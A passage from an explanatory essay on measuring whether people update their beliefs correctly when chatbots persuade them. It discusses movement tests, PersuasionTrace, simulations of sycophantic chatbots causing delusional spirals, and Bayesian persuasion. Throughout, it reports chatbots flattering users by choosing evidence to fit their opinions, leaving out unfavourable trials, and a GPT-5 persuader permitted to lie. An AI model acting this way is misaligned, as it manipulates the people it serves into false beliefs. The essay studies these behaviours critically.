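| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Her movement is more than five times the reduction in her uncertainty, and the whole excess comes from her return to 0.5. If the researcher had asked only before and after the conversation, her only reports would have been 0.5 and 0.7, and the excess would have been 0. The equality holds for a Bayesian whichever reports the researcher collects, but if someone isn't Bayesian, reports from the middle of the conversation can reveal errors that don't show up in the first and last reports.

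Even so, a perfect Bayesian could have reported this path. Perhaps, when she was at 0.8, the next piece of evidence had a 60% chance of proving the claim and a 40% chance of returning her to 0.5, and the less likely outcome occurred. The difference would be −0.12 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so its expected value is 0.

A single path is suspicious only if it moves an extreme amount. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth will have total movement above about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Four swings between 20% and 80% would produce 1.44. Too little movement in a single path isn't suspicious, because the politician's supporter may correctly go from 50% to certainty in hundreds of tiny steps.

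Over many paths, good and bad luck should cancel out. The researcher averages the difference over all steps and people, then checks whether the average is further from 0 than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when total movement in the data is at least 3. With average movement of 0.017 per person, the sleep trial would need about 180 people to reach that total.

But luck averages out only if people receive different evidence. If all 180 people read about the same favourable trial, they will all move from 30% to 46%, and each will have an excess of 0.065 despite updating perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin allow for this by treating beliefs about the same event as related when they calculate the margin of error. A study of conversations would need many separate claims as well as many people.

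### Which errors the test can find

Augenblick and Rabin used the weights on the prior and the evidence in Grether's formula to work out how four common errors affect the result. In one of their examples, a person starts with a 20% belief in a claim and sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal has a 32% chance of supporting the claim and a 68% chance of opposing it. The table extends the example to the average posterior and the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction.

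| Error | Posterior if the signal supports the claim | Posterior if it opposes the claim | Average posterior | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0 |
| Overreaction (evidence counts double) | 80% | 2% | 27% | +0.04 |
| Base-rate neglect (prior counts half) | 67% | 11% | 29% | +0.05 |
| Underreaction (evidence counts half) | 33% | 11% | 18% | −0.01 |
| Confirmation bias (prior counts double) | 20% | 2% | 7% | −0.08 |

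Overreaction produces excess movement because its effect is largest after a surprise. The overreacting person goes to 80% instead of 50% when the signal contradicts her prior, but only to 2% instead of 6% when the signal confirms it. Base-rate neglect produces excess movement more directly, since forgetting part of a prior moves a belief back towards 50%.

The test therefore can't distinguish overreaction from base-rate neglect, or underreaction from confirmation bias. It is also more sensitive to some errors than to others. In a simulation with 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, giving the prior 85% of its proper weight produced 66% too much movement. Giving the evidence 125% of its proper weight produced only 27% too much.

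Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The card players who overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence might pass the test if they saw a mixture of both. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem in their market data by testing early and late periods separately. A researcher with enough conversations could test early and late turns separately too.

### Forecasters, baseball and language models

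Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. They added the actual outcome to the end of each sequence. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random errors in reporting could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for someone whose actual belief was 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

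Prices on a betting exchange came much closer to equality, with 4.6% too much movement, or 1.2% after the researchers removed the smallest trades. An algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game had about 7% too little movement. It calculates how often teams in similar situations have won, so its probabilities can be accurate on average even though they don't follow Bayes' rule from one play to the next. A forecaster can therefore fail the test and still give good probabilities, and the algorithm's failure doesn't show that something bypassed its reasoning.

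*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the martingale property to test language models rather than people. A separate model rated how confident each answer sounded at different stages of reasoning, and the paper measured whether the starting belief predicted the change. The slope of this relationship should be 0. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject in which a model reasoned step by step, so models tended to become more committed to their initial beliefs. The average slope was about 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for questions about values. With a slope of 0.10, a model that starts at 90% is expected to rise by 8 percentage points more in one step of reasoning than a model that starts at 10%. On the forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from 0 tended to make less accurate predictions.

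### PersuasionTrace

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a research platform that asks people for their beliefs after every message from the persuader, not just before and after the conversation. The researchers analyzed 255 conversations, each with a different US participant. The persuader was GPT-5, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Most participants discussed a debating topic such as "Social media are making people stupid", while 106 discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. A control group of nine discussed something unrelated to the statement they rated.

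To look for patterns over time, Moore and colleagues sorted the 84 participants who discussed the social media claim into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on average. The other 40 moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer on average. The method produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, so finding two doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say the split mainly reflects how far people moved overall.

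They also had a language model rate each message for its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's own credibility. Among 32 participants who discussed various debating topics, people moved less when the chatbot relied more on its credibility. The same was true in 750 debates from an earlier study. Neither logic nor emotion was clearly associated with movement in either dataset, but among the 84 people in the cluster analysis, more emotional messages were associated with being in the cluster that moved further. These results are all correlations.

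The researchers then built a simulated listener. For each topic, it has a Bayesian network that links beliefs, so that a change to one changes the probabilities of the others. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans might make the social media claim more probable. A language model divides each of the persuader's messages into points and rates their direction, relevance and style. The simulator converts these ratings into likelihood ratios, updates the network and writes a reply.

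Although it is called Bayesian, the network is meant to imitate how people update, not to set a standard for how they should. A language model that rated how human the conversations seemed gave the simulator an average of 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for two simulators without the updating step. The network's likelihood ratios depend partly on the type of rhetoric that a given simulated listener is susceptible to, so an emotional appeal can count as strong evidence even if it has no bearing on the claim. Using this simulator's posterior as the warranted one would therefore treat ordinary human errors, such as giving in to flattery, as correct.

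### Could such data support the movement test?

PersuasionTrace collected reports after every message, as the movement test requires, but its data don't meet the test's other requirements. Participants rated how much they agreed with mostly subjective statements, and agreement isn't a probability. Many participants also discussed the same claim.

A less obvious problem is that the chatbot always argued against the participant's starting position. It supported the statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. Someone who starts at 80% will hear only reasons to lower her rating. If good arguments bring her to 60%, her movement is 0.04 and her uncertainty rises by 0.08, so her excess movement is 0.12. People who respond sensibly to the arguments they hear will appear to overreact, because the design pushes everyone towards the middle.

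A better study would use many factual claims, about half of them true, and ask participants how probable each one is. A coin toss would decide which side the chatbot argued for, and participants would know this. They would then have a fair chance of working out that the side it argued for is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

That knowledge matters because the equality holds on average over what the person expects, while the researcher averages over what actually happens. The two averages agree only if people's priors, and their beliefs about where the evidence comes from, are right on average. A rational listener who misjudges how the chatbot selects its evidence can therefore fail the test. Suppose everyone thinks the chatbot will report the sleep trial whatever its result, but it mentions only favourable trials. People at 30% will keep rising to 46%, which looks like too much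 movement, and people at 70% will keep rising to 82%, which looks like too little.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if researchers place no limits on how participants understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating. The movement test has the same problem because it replaces the likelihoods with an assumption about people's expectations. That assumption may be easier to defend for long-term forecasters than for people using a chatbot for the first time.

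Wrong priors sometimes matter less than this suggests. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%, their test flagged samples of 100 paths about as often as it would by chance. The simpler test of average change flagged about half of the samples. A researcher could report both tests, since a steady drift in the chatbot's direction is a reason to check what participants believed about how it chose its evidence.

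Noise in people's answers also adds movement. If someone's real belief never changes but her reports vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, each step adds 0.005 to movement on average. Over the five steps in a four-message PersuasionTrace conversation, this adds up to 0.025, more than the sleep trial should produce. Researchers could subtract the noise measured in a control group, but the group would need far more than nine people.

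Asking people for their beliefs repeatedly may have the opposite effect. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it can change how people behave and may encourage them to keep their answers stable. As with anchoring, researchers could check for this by questioning a randomly chosen group less often.

Finally, a person who never changes her answer passes the test, because both her movement and the reduction in her uncertainty are 0. Augenblick and Rabin point out that ignoring evidence looks the same as never having received it. If the woman stays near 70% because her chatbot changed the subject when a large trial found no benefit, the researcher would see no sign of a problem.

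## How a chatbot can mislead a perfect Bayesian

The tests so far all detect mistakes by the user, but a chatbot can also lead a user who makes no mistakes to a false belief. Suppose the sleep supplement doesn't work, and ten teams have tested it. Three of the trials were favourable, as one would expect by chance. A user who thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplement works asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot accurately describes only the three favourable trials. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, so weighing them correctly takes her to 77%. If the chatbot had described all ten trials, she would have fallen to 6%.

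### Face-value and selection-aware benchmarks

Whether this user passes depends on how the researcher treats the chatbot's messages. A face-value benchmark gives each message the likelihood ratio of the fact it reports, which is 2 for a favourable trial. A selection-aware benchmark compares the probability that the chatbot would send this message if the supplement worked with the probability that it would send it if the supplement didn't work.

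Suppose a chatbot describes one favourable trial whenever at least one exists. A trial is unfavourable 40% of the time if the supplement works and 70% of the time if it doesn't. With n independent trials to choose from, the likelihood ratio of the message is therefore

(1 − 0.4ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

The table applies this to a user who starts at 30%, hears about one favourable trial and moves to 46%, which is the correct update under the face-value benchmark.

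| Trials the chatbot could choose from | Likelihood ratio of the message | Selection-aware posterior | User's excess in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 46% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 41% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 34% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 31% | 0.66 |

With ten trials available, the chatbot can nearly always find a favourable one, so hearing about it is almost no evidence.

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, works out when the two readings agree. One of its examples is an old puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says B. Taken at face value, this leaves A and C equally likely to survive, so A's chance of execution seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had to name B if C was the survivor, and could have named either B or C if A was. If he chooses at random in that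 case, A's chance of execution is still 2/3.

Taking a true message at face value is correct only if the message was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition rarely holds when the possible messages overlap, as they do in the jailer puzzle. They also point out that the listener often can't know the speaker's rule for choosing a message. Chatbot users seldom know how a chatbot chooses among ten trials, just as the puzzle doesn't specify how the jailer chooses between two names.

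### A simulated user and a sycophantic chatbot

Selection can do more damage in a long conversation, because the user's own remarks can affect what the chatbot selects. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases in which people became extremely confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One user, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

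The simulated user is unsure about a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", that is in fact true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are safe, she says they are safe 70% of the time and dangerous 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.
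3. The chatbot sends her a message about one of the facts.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial reply reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever message would most increase her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the message is true. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. If she voiced the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic reply would support that one instead, because the chatbot is not designed to promote a particular opinion.

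To update her beliefs, the user must assume something about how the chatbot picks its messages. A "naive" user assumes that every message is impartial. For her, each message has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5, in favour of the side it supports. Messages for opposite sides cancel out, so only one side's lead over the other matters. If she starts at 50%, she needs odds of 99 to 1 to reach 99% confidence. Log 99 divided by log 1.5 is 11.3, so she passes 99% when one side is 12 messages ahead.

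Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false claim within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, a naive user goes this far wrong only if misleading facts happen to outnumber accurate ones by 12, and the chance of that ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate of spirals was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. Then the messages have no connection with the truth, so the user tends to become confident of whichever opinion happens to gain a lead.

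False statements alone don't explain the result. A simulated chatbot that made up messages at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals, but the rate still increased with sycophancy and was again significantly above the impartial chatbot's at 10% sycophancy.

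The chance that the next message will be misleading helps explain why a chatbot can mislead a perfect Bayesian using only true facts. The figures below follow from the model's settings.

| User's confidence in the false claim | Impartial chatbot | Always sycophantic, true facts only | Always sycophantic, free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

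When the user is 50% confident in the false claim, the truthful sycophant misleads her no more often than an impartial chatbot. But when she voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, and the chatbot will report a fact that does. Once her confidence in the false claim passes about 71%, most messages support it. She can reach that level early if she happens to see just three more misleading facts than facts supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot would probably correct her from that point, but the sycophantic one tends to push her further toward the false claim.

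In this very simple model, the user never looks anything up elsewhere and doesn't become suspicious when the chatbot agrees with both of her opinions in turn. Chandra and colleagues say that the pattern of results doesn't depend strongly on the particular numbers. Their rough estimate of sycophancy in leading models, 50% to 70%, comes from an earlier test of agreement in medical and mathematical questions, so it may not match the rate in the simulation.

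Some evidence suggests that a similar loop occurs in real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots, with a language model labelling the messages that endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first than the user's influence on the chatbot, but it faded more slowly. Many of these people came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, and an unmeasured factor could have driven both sides of the conversation. The labels also don't show how confident anyone was, so the study can't establish whether users updated correctly on what they read.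 *DelusionEval* (Moore et al., 2026) reports that contemporary chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an "informed" user, who knows how sycophantic replies work but not how common they are. She starts out considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and each message changes her beliefs about both the claim and the chatbot. If the chatbot is highly sycophantic, she generally finds out and discounts its messages, so her confidence in the claim stays near 50%.

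This protects her well but not completely. Her rate of catastrophic spirals was at most about 1.5%, compared with up to 50% for naive users. When the chatbot could invent facts, her rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell at higher levels, where sycophancy is easy to spot. The chatbot that reported only true facts was more effective against informed users than the one that could invent them, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

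Probability theory limits the informed user's risk of becoming confident in a falsehood. Suppose a Bayesian starts at 50% on a true claim and has the right theory of her evidence. Her odds that the claim is false start at 1 and stay at 1 on average, so the chance that they ever reach 99, or 99% confidence that it is false, is at most 1 in 99. The informed user's theory is right on average across the rates of sycophancy she considers possible, so her average risk across those rates can't exceed about 1%. The danger to the "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore comes mostly from the naive user's mistaken theory of the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

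Real users may be closer to the naive one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, and most didn't notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

Telling people about sycophancy also seems to help less than the simulation suggests. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, but had no detectable effect on how far they thought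 they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The estimates are uncertain enough that the warning may have had a small benefit, and being in the right isn't the type of factual claim that the benchmark requires. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, which the warning didn't change. If so, these people weren't treating the chatbot's agreement as evidence, and a model of Bayesian updating leaves out the main cause of its influence.

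### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a chatbot that produces examples as if the user's guess were true. They proved that these examples do not change the average belief of naive Bayesian users, even though individual users become more and more certain.

To illustrate the proof with the supplement, suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that it works, and so guesses that it works with probability 0.3. The chatbot then describes a trial like those she would see if her guess were right. The trial is favourable with probability 0.6 if she guessed that the supplement works and 0.3 if she guessed that it doesn't. The overall chance of a favourable trial is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. This is the chance she expected, so by the martingale property the average belief of such users stays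 at 30%.

This happens whether or not the supplement works. Real trials would have raised the average to 36% if it worked and lowered it to 28% if it didn't. If the conversations go on long enough, about 30% of users will become sure that the supplement works and about 70% that it doesn't, whatever the truth is.

These users would also pass the movement test, because messages arrive exactly as often as they expect. A researcher could detect the problem only by adding the true answer to the end of each sequence of beliefs, as Augenblick and Rabin did for their forecasters.

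Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The table shows four of the five groups.

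| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, where the chatbot praised participants' thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

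A simplified version of the puzzle shows why an example that fits a participant's guess is so misleading. Suppose she thinks the rule is either "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers", with a 50% chance of each, and that all the numbers lie between 2 and 20. She guesses the narrower rule, and the chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. Only 8 sequences fit the narrower rule, but 1,000 fit the broader one. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8, 10, 12 would be 125 times as probable under the narrower rule, and she should be 99% sure that rule is right. But if the chatbot only shows sequences that fit her guess, it would pick from the same 8 under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 50%.

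The default chatbot thus behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The gap in discovery between fitting and contradicting sequences could have been due to chance, and the comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot was exploratory. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. Participants could change their guess between rounds, so their confidence scores don't measure belief in a fixed claim and can't be used to calculate whether they updated correctly. The scores show only that the default chatbot left people slightly surer of guesses that were nearly always wrong.

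### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who selects evidence can still influence people who know exactly how it was selected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially think there is a 30% chance of guilt.

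The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but has to report the result honestly. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so any other result proves innocence. An incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict.

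| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| One that reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, and her beliefs are correct. He can't raise her average belief in guilt above 30%, but he can choose how her beliefs vary around that average, so he makes them land exactly at her threshold for conviction as often as possible. Because she knows his strategy, she can give the result the right weight, but she still lacks the evidence he avoided collecting. She is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

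A company that sells supplements could do the same to customers who start at 30% and buy at 50%. With a test of this design, 60% of them would buy, and every one of them would pass both the face-value and the selection-aware benchmark. (The two are the same here, because the company reports every result.)

The example requires the prosecutor to commit to an investigation before he knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would do just as well if he could withhold results, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had chosen and could verify whatever he reported. A sender who can't commit to a strategy never gains more than one who can, so their model gives an upper limit on what this kind of persuasion can achieve.

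Language models can learn to select information to persuade. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to design tests in which one model tried to change another's position on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model, gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Training also made a small model more persuasive, including against models it hadn't practised on. The listeners were all models, so the gains don't show how well these strategies would work on people.

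### Finding out how a chatbot selects evidence

A selection-aware benchmark could flag the naive users in the simulations, but the researcher needs to know what the chatbot would have said in other circumstances, which a transcript doesn't show. For clinical trials, the researcher could search a public registry to see how many trials the chatbot left out. For sycophancy, they could ask the chatbot the same question many times, posing as a believer in some conversations and a sceptic in others. If it describes a favourable trial to 90% of the believers and 20% of the sceptics, the user's opinion strongly affects which evidence she sees.

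An ordinary user can't easily do either of these things, so it isn't obvious what she should conclude from a message. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) proposes a cautious answer for someone who doesn't know the selection rule. Suppose a friend rolls a fair die and can say only "it's 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it's 3, 4, 5 or 6". The friend says the first. Taken at face value, this gives 3 a probability of 1/4. But the friend could have said either sentence after rolling a 3, and if they choose at random when both are true, the probability is only 1/6.

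Van Ommen and colleagues recommend the probabilities that limit the expected error under the worst possible selection rule. Here these are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. This is a reasonable standard for a careful user, though it still requires a list of the messages she could have received. Van Ommen and colleagues admit that few speakers try to be as uninformative as possible. For open conversations, it would be more practical to calculate the warranted posterior under several plausible selection rules and report the range. For the user who heard about one favourable trial, the range would be 31% to 46% if the chatbot had between one and ten trials to choose from.

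People can also fail to allow for selection even when they know the rule. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if that side had fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

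In one round, most participants saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers averaged 130, but the two hidden ones had to be below 100. Numbers below 100 averaged 70, so the best estimate was 110. The participants' mean estimate was 119. A control group also saw 70 in place of each hidden number, and their mean estimate was 110.

The average combines many participants who correctly allowed for the hidden numbers with many others who averaged only the numbers they could see. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't noticeably help, but a reminder to think about the hidden numbers roughly halved the neglect. Enke concludes that the missing information often doesn't come to mind at all. A similar reminder in a chatbot, such as "What might this answer have left out?", would be worth testing and may work better than a general warning about sycophancy.

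### The user's updating or the chatbot's conduct

Enke's participants who averaged the visible numbers made a reasoning error, because they had all the information they needed to correct for selection. The naive user in the simulation instead has a mistaken belief about how the chatbot behaves. If a researcher asked for her likelihoods, she would say 3/5 and 2/5, and her posterior follows from them, so she passes the coherence benchmark. Whether she is to blame for her mistake depends on what she could have found out, for example from a company disclosure or from seeing the chatbot agree with two opposite opinions.

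Chandra and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't treat delusional spirals as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Their simulation supports the weaker conclusion that a spiral can happen without irrationality. It doesn't show that the people in the reported cases reasoned well, and two of them carried on even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

A chatbot can be at fault even when the user reasons well. The clearest sign is that it chooses evidence based on what the user wants to hear rather than what is true, and a researcher can test for this without measuring anyone's beliefs. Such a chatbot would also count as manipulative by the test in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, since its method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons. A rule against false statements would matter for chatbots that argue with invented facts, but it would still permit this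 one to describe three favourable trials and leave out the other seven.

Bad results don't prove misconduct, since an impartial chatbot will occasionally mislead a naive user when it happens to present facts that favor the wrong conclusion. If a company explained exactly how its chatbot selected evidence, users who understood the explanation could form correct beliefs, as the judge does, but they could still object that the company had designed the chatbot to tell them just enough to make them buy.

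## What AI persuasion experiments show when set against the benchmark

The largest experiments on AI persuasion show that chatbots change people's minds, but the researchers did not calculate how much people should have changed their minds. They compared the changes with those after an unrelated chat, a set of information cards or a conversation with a human debater. Readers have to work out what a Bayesian comparison would require, and some published results come much closer than others to allowing one.

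### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). A randomly chosen group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given their reasons and instructions to argue against the theory. A control group talked with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

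Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted participants from the first study again after two months, the effect had not faded. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

The control group shows only how far beliefs would have moved without the arguments, including the tendency of high first ratings to drift back towards the middle. To judge how far the arguments should have moved beliefs, a researcher would need a likelihood ratio for what the model told each person. Because the model tailored its arguments to each believer, that would mean rating more than a thousand different transcripts.

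The question, at least, suits the benchmark, because people rate how confident they are in a factual statement. Their answers are close to probabilities, so a researcher can reasonably convert them into implied likelihood ratios, the strength of evidence that would make each change correct.

### Converting points into likelihood ratios

Suppose one believer goes from 80 to 64 and another from 98 to 82. Both move 16 points, about the size of the effect in the first study. The first believer's odds fall from 4 to 1.78, which implies evidence of 2.25 to 1 against the theory. The second believer's odds fall from 49 to about 4.6, which implies evidence of about 10.8 to 1 against it.

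| Before | After | Implied strength of the evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 42% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 64% | 2.25 to 1 |
| 90% | 74% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 98% | 82% | 10.8 to 1 |

Converting published averages to ratios in the same way can mislead, because an average can hide very different individual changes. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report that average belief in one group fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which would convert to about 2.1 to 1. But suppose one person goes from 98 to 82 and another from 62 to 46. Their average goes from 80 to 64, which suggests a ratio of 2.25, while their own ratios are 10.8 and 1.9, which average to 4.5 on a log scale. The group average also goes from 80 to 64 if three people stay at 80, each with an implied ratio of 1, and a fourth falls to 16, with a ratio of 21 to 1 against the theory.

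Real participants responded very differently from one another. In that same group, 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it, although the average stayed well above 50. A researcher therefore has to convert each person's ratings to log odds separately, treating answers of 100 as ranges, and then subtract the control group's average change.

Even a correct conversion shows only how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change in belief, not how strong it was. For some of these theories, 2.25 to 1 looks like too small a response. Some people, for example, think the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave. In the follow-up, the model claimed, among other things, that the flag had a rod along its top edge and that a hoax would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. An expert panel would probably put the combined evidence well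 above 2.25 to 1 against a hoax, so a believer who went from 80% to 64% would have under-updated by the outside benchmark. The effects in these experiments are large compared with those of most attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs, but they may still be smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

A small part of the 2024 data helps test whether the model could talk people out of anything. In 1.2% of cases, participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief in it did not fall detectably, and the estimated effect differed significantly from the effect on other conspiracy beliefs. We would hope to see this if people were responding to good evidence, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few of these participants.

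### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* tested which features of the conversation mattered. Its first study, with 1,290 people, repeated the original conversation and changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the original conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
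| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants gave the first rating before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed credibly from the original, although the study could easily have missed differences of less than about six points. In a second study, which used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat.

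Without facts, the AI still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it asked people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

If those conversations contained no evidence, none of the 3.8-point change was warranted. But an AI's disagreement can be evidence. Suppose a participant is 80% confident in a conspiracy theory and thinks the AI would reject 90% of false conspiracy theories and 70% of true ones. The AI's disagreement is then about 1.3 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, which should lower her confidence to 76%. A perfect Bayesian could therefore have changed their mind about as much as these participants did, and so could someone who responded only to the emotional appeals.

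The experiment shows that facts and reasoning, or something that came with them, produced about two thirds of the original effect. The researchers acknowledge that their instruction removed several things together, including sources and precise detail. The result doesn't show that participants gave the evidence its proper weight, because people who give every fact half or double its proper weight will also move much less when the facts are removed.

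The researchers' analysis of the messages has a similar limitation. A language model rated how much the AI's first message used various strategies. Each standard deviation increase in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, while building rapport made almost no difference. These ratings measure how much a message relied on evidence, not how strong that evidence was. A Bayesian analysis would have raters estimate the likelihood ratio of the evidence each person received, then check whether stronger evidence changed people's beliefs more, and by the amount the ratio implies.

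People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. A Bayesian who thought the source was more reliable would do the same, so this result doesn't show that people deferred blindly to the AI.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

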